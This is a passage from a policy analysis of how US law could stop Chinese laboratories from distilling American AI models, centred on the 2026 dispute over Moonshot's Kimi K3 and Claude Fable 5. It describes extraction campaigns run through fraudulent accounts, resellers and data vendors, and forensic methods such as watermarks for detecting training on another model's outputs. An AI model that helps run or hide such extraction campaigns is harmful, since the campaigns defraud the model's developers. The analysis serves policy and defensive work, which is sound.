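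The government solved a similar problem for ordinary cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an exemption in a 2015 law that was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Distillation doesn't fit easily under either the statement or the exemption, because an attacker may use a commercial service under a false name without breaking into anything. An article in Just Security recommends that the two agencies first issue a new statement and that Congress then add an exemption.

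Privacy law is a separate obstacle, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of suspicious prompts. Two providers that received the same prompt would find matching codes without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the companies would need a type that gives similar codes for similar prompts.

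Sharing warnings about customers would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flagged a startup in Toronto and the others acted on the warning, the startup could lose access to every leading US model in a day without learning why. Companies could reduce this risk by exchanging the evidence, such as a payment method or a pattern of prompts, and letting each provider decide for itself what to do about the customer.

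## Enforcing a training-use ban: proving where a model's abilities came from

To enforce a training-use ban, officials would have to show that a particular set of answers went into training a particular model, not just identify a customer. In July 2026, the US government said this had happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July, Moonshot released K3, an open model that scored close to the best US models on several rankings. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft". He said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many of their models (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable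 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers quickly objected that officials had not backed up the charge. Some added that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. That affects whether "theft" is the right word, but Congress could ban training on outputs whether or not anyone owns them.

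In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their joint advisory, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their passage on Moonshot lists models and skills, but gives no query count, no samples and no dates for the Fable data. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so it mixes ordinary use of an open model with the conduct the agencies condemn.

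Anthropic's September report supports part of the charge. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and said the company had saved Claude's reasoning to train its own models. But Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, an older line than Fable. Only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt it describes on Fable was by Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which gave up. The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude is fairly good if one trusts Anthropic's logs, but there is little public evidence that it trained K3 on Fable. The government may know more than it has published.

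Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had opened to the public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that the company had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian didn't mention that Fable had also been public for three days in June, before Lutnick's order, which means Moonshot could have first queried it about five weeks before K3 launched.

The short window makes it very unlikely that Fable's answers shaped K3's early training, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if training used all of them on every token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens of Fable's answers would take about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A cluster of 760 H100 chips, the size at which the November chip rule begins to require a license, could do that in about 16 hours.

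The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made a different argument in *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026). It credited K3's performance to Moonshot's published research on model architecture, which it said made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. The research is good evidence of original engineering, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because a laboratory can design its own architecture and still train on the outputs of another company's model.

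China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both statements could be true, but saying that distillation is widespread sounds like a defense of the conduct the ministry denied.

### What logs, timing and records can prove

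To fully prove the charge against K3, the government would have to show that Moonshot obtained Fable's answers, that it trained K3 on them, and that this made K3 noticeably better. A law could leave out the last requirement, as both extraction bills do. Whether K3 improved would still matter to the penalty, since blocking a large company's property is hard to justify if the answers made no difference.

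Provider logs are the best evidence that a laboratory obtained a model's answers, but they seldom show what it did with them. The exceptions are laboratories that also use Claude for programming, because the logs are then almost a record of the training itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs.

The timing of queries can suggest their purpose. Xiaomi offered free use of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and saved its users' conversations. Anthropic says Xiaomi replayed such conversations to Claude, and that most of these requests began just as the free period was ending. This fits a plan to collect realistic prompts and then get better answers to them, but timing alone can't show whether the requests were for training or testing.

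Internal records would be much stronger evidence. If investigators had a laboratory's training set, they could compare its text with the provider's logs, and long identical answers would show where the data came from. Messages between engineers, or a former employee's testimony, could show which model the laboratory had trained on that data.

Most of these records are in China. The country's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations there to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and Beijing has little reason to grant it. CNAS cites remarks by a researcher at Fudan University and a former ByteDance engineer as signs that Chinese developers rely on distillation, but such remarks describe the industry in general and would not prove anything about a particular model.

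### Traces in the finished model

When a laboratory publishes its model, as Moonshot did, investigators can examine it without anyone's cooperation. Researchers have tried several ways to detect whether such a model was trained on another model's outputs.

"Watermark," the word Bessent used, is a technical term for a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately builds into its model's choice of words. The pattern is too faint for readers to notice, but a test can detect it. In a 2024 paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues found that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the pattern. They could detect such training with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

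This would be excellent evidence, but only if the developer had watermarked the teacher model's answers in advance. When Anthropic wrote about distillation in September, it described accounts, prompts and traffic but mentioned no watermark. Bessent may have meant that the Chinese models resembled American ones.

Without a watermark, investigators have to rely on patterns that the student model picked up unintentionally from its teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Who Taught You That?*, by training students on the outputs of several teachers, for tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, and then trying to identify each student's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable, but sentence structure worked better because students tended to reproduce the sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech that their teacher used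 often.

The experiment assumed that the true teacher was on a list of candidates. A real investigation is harder because the model may have had no teacher, or several. A test that always selects the most similar candidate would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that had none.

Another 2025 paper, *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, presents a method for detecting whether a student was trained on a particular question. Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilities that a student assigns to the words it writes. These probabilities tend to be close to 1 on questions from its distillation set, while on new questions the student more often chooses unlikely words. On one public data set, their method identified 47 percent of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

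Those rates are too poor to show whether a laboratory trained on any one prompt, but a provider's logs may contain thousands. Suppose a laboratory sent Claude 1,000 unusual prompts. The test should flag about 470 of them if the laboratory trained on them, and about 10 if it didn't. Chance could hardly explain such a difference. Investigators could check the false-alarm rate by running the test on similar prompts that the laboratory never sent.

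Even so, the result would show only that the student had trained on the questions, not that it had learned Claude's answers to them. If the laboratory took its prompts from a public collection, it might have trained on the same prompts with answers from its own model. The error rates could also be much worse for a model like K3, which is far larger than the students in such experiments.

### Why resemblance is weak proof

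If a Chinese chatbot tells a user that it is Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, or it may have learned the phrase from the many chatbot conversations people post on the public web. The user may also be talking to Claude itself. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed its customers the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them.

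Similar training methods can produce similar models too. If two developers buy exercises from the same supplier and reward the same kind of step-by-step solution, their models may explain algebra in much the same way. Investigators would need to compare the suspected model with other models of its generation, not just with its supposed teacher.

Models also inherit habits from one another. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). If K2.5 had learned habits from Claude, Inkling could share them, even if Thinking Machines had never sent Claude a prompt.

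A training-use ban would therefore have to specify whether it covers indirect copying. If it did, an American company could break the law by training on the answers of a freely available model whose history it can't check. If it didn't, one Chinese laboratory could distill Claude and publish the resulting model, and every other laboratory could lawfully train on that model's answers. A reasonable compromise would cover indirect copying only when the developer knew that the model it copied had itself been trained in violation of the ban.

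### How much distillation contributes

Estimates of how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation vary widely. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to spend so much on distillation without benefiting. This spending shows that the laboratories consider the answers worth the price, but stolen credentials and shared subscriptions keep that price low, so even a modest gain might justify it.

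The amount of text gives a rough idea of what training on it could achieve. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the exchanges' total would be larger than DeepSeek's set "by orders of magnitude".

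The three laboratories did not take equal shares of the exchanges, and DeepSeek had only about 150,000. If these were of average length, they came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. A third of all the exchanges would be 8 to 21 times as large as that set.

Moonshot took much more. At the same average length, its 23 million exchanges from May through July would come to between 220 billion and 580 billion tokens, although some of the exchanges may have taken place after K3's release. That is a very large amount for fine-tuning but small compared with the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2. Claude's answers could have had a large effect on how a Moonshot model reasons and writes code even if they made up only a few percent of its training data.

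Fedasiuk doubts the larger claims. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get models started on reasoning, but attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning. He also believes Moonshot developed its work on teams of cooperating AI agents itself. He thinks stopping the campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Kratsios himself wrote in April that the copies did not match the full abilities of US models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

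Measuring directly how much distillation contributed to a model's abilities would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the laboratory's starting model nor its data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that technical skills are easier to distill, or just that Chinese companies spend more on skills that customers pay for.

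Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. The company also found that student models could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from answers that barely mention those subjects. If that holds generally, an official couldn't judge the danger of a training set by reading it.

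The evidence best supports the view that distillation gives Chinese laboratories a real advantage in reasoning and coding, though of unknown size, and that they also do serious research of their own. A law that made prosecutors prove the size of the advantage would be almost impossible to enforce. Congress would do better to forbid the training and use the volume of model answers to guide the penalty.

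### When someone else sells the answers

An access ban doesn't cover laboratories that buy a model's answers from someone else, but a training-use ban could. For example, Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included users' exchanges with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services.

In such a case, the provider's logs would contain the exchanges, but these would be the ordinary work of thousands of unconnected customers and would look like it. For proof, investigators would need the vendor's contracts, payment records and delivered files.

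According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company with no visible link to it to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' conversations for training. The shell company needed accounts, so an access ban could reach this business if someone traced its ownership.

Some of the suppliers may be American. In a joint report released on November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the seven-month investigation behind the report. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also drew on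 classified briefings and the September advisory, and the report has a classified annex.

The investigation was mainly about why American companies adopt Chinese models, and the records of three such companies are better evidence of that than of a trade in training data. The finding's wording also covers more than model outputs. American data companies pay experts to write difficult problems and solutions, and build simulated workplaces where models can practice. CNAS notes that China's industry for such material is relatively undeveloped. If an American company sold a Chinese laboratory 10,000 problems written by human chemists, it would help train a Chinese model, but a ban on training with a model's outputs wouldn't apply.

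When a US model's outputs are sold, an American seller would be the easiest party to hold responsible, because courts can order it to hand over contracts and it usually knows who is paying. Congress could forbid US companies to sell a model's outputs to buyers they know will train on them without the developer's permission. Enforcing that rule wouldn't require inspecting data centers in China. But the rule wouldn't cover foreign vendors, and some of the trade would probably move to them.

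### Training abroad and weights that nobody can recall

The United States can pass a law that covers training in Beijing, but it can't send inspectors there. Even if a US court ruled against an absent Chinese company, the company might have no US assets to seize. In practice, the government would rely mostly on the Entity List and blocking sanctions, which work through American suppliers and banks.

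Z.ai is already on the Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, yet Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to it in 17 days of June and July 2026. This suggests the limits of listing, which made it harder for Z.ai to buy American goods but did not keep it from using fraudulent accounts.

The government could ask for an American company's model to be destroyed. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A similar order would be useless against K3, because people around the world can already keep copies of its weights.

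The government could still restrict the student model's market by forbidding US cloud companies to offer it after finding that its developer had broken a training-use ban. These companies sell access to open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Losing those sales would reduce Moonshot's revenue and give it a reason to behave differently next time, but it would also raise costs for American customers. According to Fortune, K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Fable costs $50, so a company that buys a billion output tokens a month would pay $35,000 more each month if it had to switch to Fable. The penalty would not affect copies that people run on their own machines.

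### Could a student model count as a product of US technology?

A student model trained on Claude's answers is, in the everyday sense, a product of US technology. If the foreign direct product rule covered the model, moving its weights from China to another country could require a US license.

The existing direct product rule fits student models badly. The EAR define a direct product as the "immediate product" of using technology or software. The immediate product of running Claude is an answer. The student model is produced one step later, by a training process that may also use Chinese software, Chinese engineers and many other sources of data. Most answers are also not controlled technology, so they could not on their own bring the student under the rule.

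BIS could write a new foreign direct product rule that named certain US models and covered any model trained on their outputs. Its 2025 rule similarly covered foreign-made weights based on the chips used to train them. But investigators can trace chips through purchase records and inspect the buildings that house them. A rule based on training data would, like any other training-use ban, require proof that a model was trained on the restricted outputs. Exporters would need that proof too, because a company in Singapore can't tell by looking at a model whether it was trained on Claude's outputs.

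The exclusion for published information is a bigger difficulty. Unless BIS changed it, a distilled model would no longer be subject to the EAR once its developer posted the weights online. The rule would then restrict only laboratories that kept their models private, which is the opposite of what a policy against the spread of dangerous abilities should do. Neither of the extraction bills takes this approach, nor does the November chip rule. It would make most sense for a closed student model that a Chinese company wanted to install in data centers abroad, because there would be a file to control and a known company sending it.

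## Six transactions under each kind of rule

The rules are easiest to compare when they all apply to the same facts. Suppose a US developer offers a closed frontier model through an API. Its terms forbid training other models on the outputs, but it accepts customers from every country. Six users then benefit from the model, directly or indirectly:

1. A Shanghai retailer runs a customer-service bot on it.
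2. A Chinese citizen on a work visa uses it to write code for a US chip-design company in California.
3. A Chinese laboratory sends it a million prompts about coding and mathematics through resellers in Singapore and trains a model on the answers.
4. The same laboratory buys a similar set of answers from a US data supplier, which was a lawful customer of the developer.
5. A Toronto laboratory opens an account in its own name and trains on the answers, in breach of the terms.
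6. A Seoul laboratory downloads an open model that a Chinese company distilled from the US model, and fine-tunes it.

Nobody here is on the Entity List or works for a military intelligence service, so those controls don't affect the results.

The table assumes each rule is legally valid. "Disputed" therefore means lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the rule covers the transaction. The weights control is entry 4E091 as it stood before BIS removed it in November 2026. The ban on all foreign persons has the scope of the June letter to Anthropic. The ban on companies headquartered in D:5 countries also covers their foreign subsidiaries and any access through someone else.

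| Transaction | Weights control | Ban on access by all foreign persons | Ban on access by companies headquartered in D:5 countries | Control of particular answers | Training-use ban as H.R. 8283 defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shanghai retailer's bot | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2. Engineer on a work visa | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered |
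| 3. Chinese laboratory using resellers | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 4. Chinese laboratory buying from a US supplier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed |
| 5. Toronto laboratory breaching the terms | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 6. Seoul laboratory fine-tuning an open model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

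Four of the six transactions involve training, and the other two are the retailer's and the engineer's. The ban on all foreign persons covers two of the four training transactions and also stops the retailer and the engineer. The headquarters ban covers one of the four and stops the retailer. H.R. 8283 covers two of the four, or three if the government wins the argument about the data supplier, and doesn't affect the retailer or the engineer.

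The weights control covers nothing because the US model's weights are never transferred. The Seoul laboratory does download a file of weights, but the control exempts published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) says this exemption depends on the terms of the model's license, so a company that posts its weights but forbids others to share them may not have published them in the legal sense. Even if the weights were not exempt, whether the control applied would depend on how much computing went into the model and where the file was going, not on whether the model learned from a US one.

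### The retailer and the engineer

The retailer's bot tells shoppers when their parcels will arrive. Both access bans would shut it down. The retailer might not be the developer's customer if it bought the bot from a US software company that built it on the model. In that case, the software company would also have to find out who its own customers were. Mayer Brown warns that the June letter, read broadly, could cover any company offering AI-driven cloud products.

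The engineer loses access only under the ban on all foreign persons. Even under that ban, an engineer with a green card could send the same prompts from the same desk without a license.

The developer may know only that a California company has an account, while the company knows who is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and their customers to consider controls for checking users' nationality. Employers may be nervous about asking for this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include a question from an employer who believed equal-employment rules prohibited collecting it.

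A headquarters ban avoids most of this, because the engineer works for an American company. But if a Chinese company bought the employer, everyone there would lose access, including the US citizens.

The control on particular answers might also affect the engineer, depending on the code. Code for a payroll program would need no license, but source code for designing an advanced chip could be a deemed export to China that needs one. The employer may already have a license to show the engineer such code. It is unclear whether that license would also cover the model's developer, or which of the two companies is releasing the code when the engineer asks a model to write it.

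An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so the developer might need no license for the same code. This rule makes sense in a system based on destinations, but it is a poor way to predict whether someone will pass code to a Chinese company.

H.R. 8283 doesn't cover the retailer or the engineer because neither is copying a model. The engineer's case would be less clear at an AI company. The bill's definition covers extracting a model's capabilities to "develop" another AI model, and programmers at AI companies use models every day to write the code that trains new ones. Calling that extraction would be a stretch, since the new model doesn't learn from the old one's answers. But a developer's terms could forbid this use of a model, and the bill has no exception for programming help.

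### The four that involve training

Both access bans cover the laboratory that uses resellers, but only if the provider can tell who is behind the accounts. H.R. 8283 covers the laboratory because the laboratory violated the developer's terms by training on the answers. The bill probably would not cover the Singapore resellers, because this developer has no location restriction for them to get around.

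If the laboratory buys the answers from the US supplier instead, it gets much the same training set without using the model. The supplier is American, so neither access ban applies to its account. Whether H.R. 8283 applies may depend on whether the laboratory ordered the answers in advance or picked an existing set from a catalog. The bill has no penalty for the supplier in either case.

The Toronto laboratory is the hardest of the six to judge because whether a rule should cover it depends on what it is building. It might be building a spam filter, or a powerful hacking model that it plans to publish. H.R. 8283 treats these the same, since building either one would breach the developer's terms.

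In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues that federal sanctions should not depend on private terms of service. They should instead require intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. This test would exclude the Toronto laboratory, which used its own name, but still cover a laboratory that lied to get its accounts. It would also fit better with Maldonado's proposal for common rules with allies, because Canada is unlikely to help the United States with Chinese laboratories if the United States is sanctioning Canadian ones for breach of contract.

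But the narrower definition works only if the developer refuses to serve the laboratories that worry the government. The developer in this example accepts Chinese customers, so the Chinese laboratory could drop the resellers, register honestly and train on the answers. It would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its account, but its conduct would not meet Maldonado's definition, which requires fraud.

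No rule in the table covers the Seoul laboratory. H.R. 8283 protects only closed models, and this laboratory never queried one. The Chinese company that distilled the US model may have committed an extraction attack, but punishing that company wouldn't remove its model from the internet. Just Security cites research on China's AI industry that found that the abilities a few laboratories extract spread to others through open models and published techniques, in a way that controls on particular companies "cannot easily reach".

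### Who has to act, and when

Under either access ban, the provider has to check the customer before sending the first answer, using a passport or residence permit for one ban and ownership records for the other. It has to keep checking because immigration status and company ownership can change. The customer's purpose doesn't matter, which simplifies the decision but also means the retailer loses its bot.

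A control on particular answers requires the provider to check the text of each answer as well as the user's nationality and location. For the chip-design engineer, the provider might have to classify each new file of code while the engineer waits.

Whoever sends the file would have to comply with the weights control before sending it. The developer can count the computing used in training and check where the recipient is headquartered. For a model built from published weights, it also has to work out whether an exclusion applies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a company could classify its own model using BIS guidance, or rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. WilmerHale reports that BIS also warned cloud companies that they would "have aided and abetted" a violation if a customer trained controlled weights on their servers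 and exported them illegally with the help of their services.

Under H.R. 8283, the laboratory must not train on the model's answers, and officials act only after it has queried the model. Officials need to know how the laboratory got the answers and what it wanted them for, and they would rely mostly on logs that developers choose to share. This could take months, while a laboratory querying at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign against Claude could collect a million answers in about eight hours.

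In the sale by the US supplier, the seller has the most useful information because it knows who is paying and may well know why. The developer sees only an ordinary American account. Yet none of the five rules requires the supplier to do anything, as long as the answers contain no controlled technology.

### Open access with a cutoff

A combined rule could allow foreign access by default but forbid training on a model's answers without the developer's permission, however a company got the answers. It could also require US companies to cut off any company that officials find has broken the training ban. Congress would have to create that ban, and it should probably also grant an explicit power to order the cutoff, because it is disputed whether access is an export.

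The combined rule handles the retailer and the engineer much better than the ban on all foreign persons does, because they can use the model without proving their nationality or explaining their purpose. But if the cutoff extended to related companies, the retailer could still lose its bot because of what an AI laboratory in the same group did. Alibaba, for example, owns both online shops and an AI laboratory.

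The rule also handles answers bought from the US supplier better than H.R. 8283 does, because it wouldn't matter who sent the prompts. But cutting off a laboratory that has no account would achieve little, so the rule would also need to ban US companies from knowingly selling answers for unauthorized training.

An access ban at least forces the laboratory using resellers to spend money on hiding, while the combined rule would let it buy answers openly until someone proved a violation. By then it would have its training set, so the cutoff would protect only later models. Protecting them still has some value, because laboratories such as MiniMax want answers from each new generation of US models.

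Open access could also make resellers easier to investigate. Ordinary Chinese customers who want Claude now need resellers too, and their requests help hide the laboratories' requests. Suppose resellers run 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of which serve laboratories. If the customers behind 8,100 of the others switched to accounts of their own, the laboratories' share would rise from 10 percent to about 53 percent. The benefit depends on developers choosing to sell to China, and Anthropic could keep its own restrictions even if the law didn't require them.

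The combined rule would penalize the Toronto laboratory less severely than H.R. 8283, which allows the President to block the laboratory's property. But the combined rule would still forbid the spam filter unless Congress exempted minor copying.

The rule does almost nothing about the Seoul laboratory. Officials could publish a finding that the open model came from illegal training, which would warn anyone considering building on it. Forbidding its use would be harder to justify, because many people would have adopted it by then. Just Security points out that blocking sanctions would raise difficult questions for US companies with products built on Chinese open models.

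### The new problem of proof

A headquarters ban requires officials to show only that a company is Chinese. Before cutting off a company under the combined rule, they would have to show that it had trained a model on the answers without permission, which is the hardest fact to establish in this subject.

Suppose 200 foreign companies buy answers in bulk, and 20 of them secretly train models on those answers. A review of the developer's logs flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 18 of the other 180, perhaps because their business is testing models. If officials acted on the logs alone, half the companies they cut off would be innocent. Suppose officials also required matching traces in the company's own model, and this second test confirmed half of the flagged guilty companies and only 2 percent of the flagged innocent ones. They would then cut off nine guilty companies and almost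 no innocent ones, but 11 of the 20 guilty companies would keep their access. These numbers are invented, but any standard of proof would involve some trade-off between cutting off innocent companies and missing guilty ones.

Requiring traces would also favor secretive laboratories, because a company that kept its weights private would give investigators much less to test.

Officials could instead act on strong evidence from logs and let the company clear itself by showing its training records. That seems fair for the Toronto laboratory, which could hand its records to an auditor. An innocent Chinese laboratory might be unable to do the same, because it could need Beijing's approval under China's Data Security Law, and Beijing could refuse.

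The evidence would come largely from developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Maldonado raises this objection to the public list in H.R. 8283 and proposes that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name on it, without revealing classified sources. A summary would matter even more under the combined rule, because a finding would cut a company off from every US provider at once. Officials could also use help judging the developers' evidence. The October bill on NIST guidance, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), might be a start. Maldonado wants NIST's standards to cover forensic attribution, which means tracing an attack to whoever was behind it.

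A sensible version would have two stages. A developer could suspend a suspicious account based on its own logs, as its terms already allow. The government would order a wider cutoff only with separate evidence of training, such as a supplier's contract or traces in the finished model. It could restore access if the company stopped training on the outputs and accepted checks. Just Security similarly argues for keeping the penalties in H.R. 8283 optional, because officials can bargain with a threat they are free to withdraw.

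After a cutoff, the provider would still have to recognize the company when it returned under another name. An access ban requires the same work, but for a whole country instead of a short list of companies. Congress would also have to write a new provision on resellers, because the one in H.R. 8283 would not apply to a cutoff based on a company's conduct.
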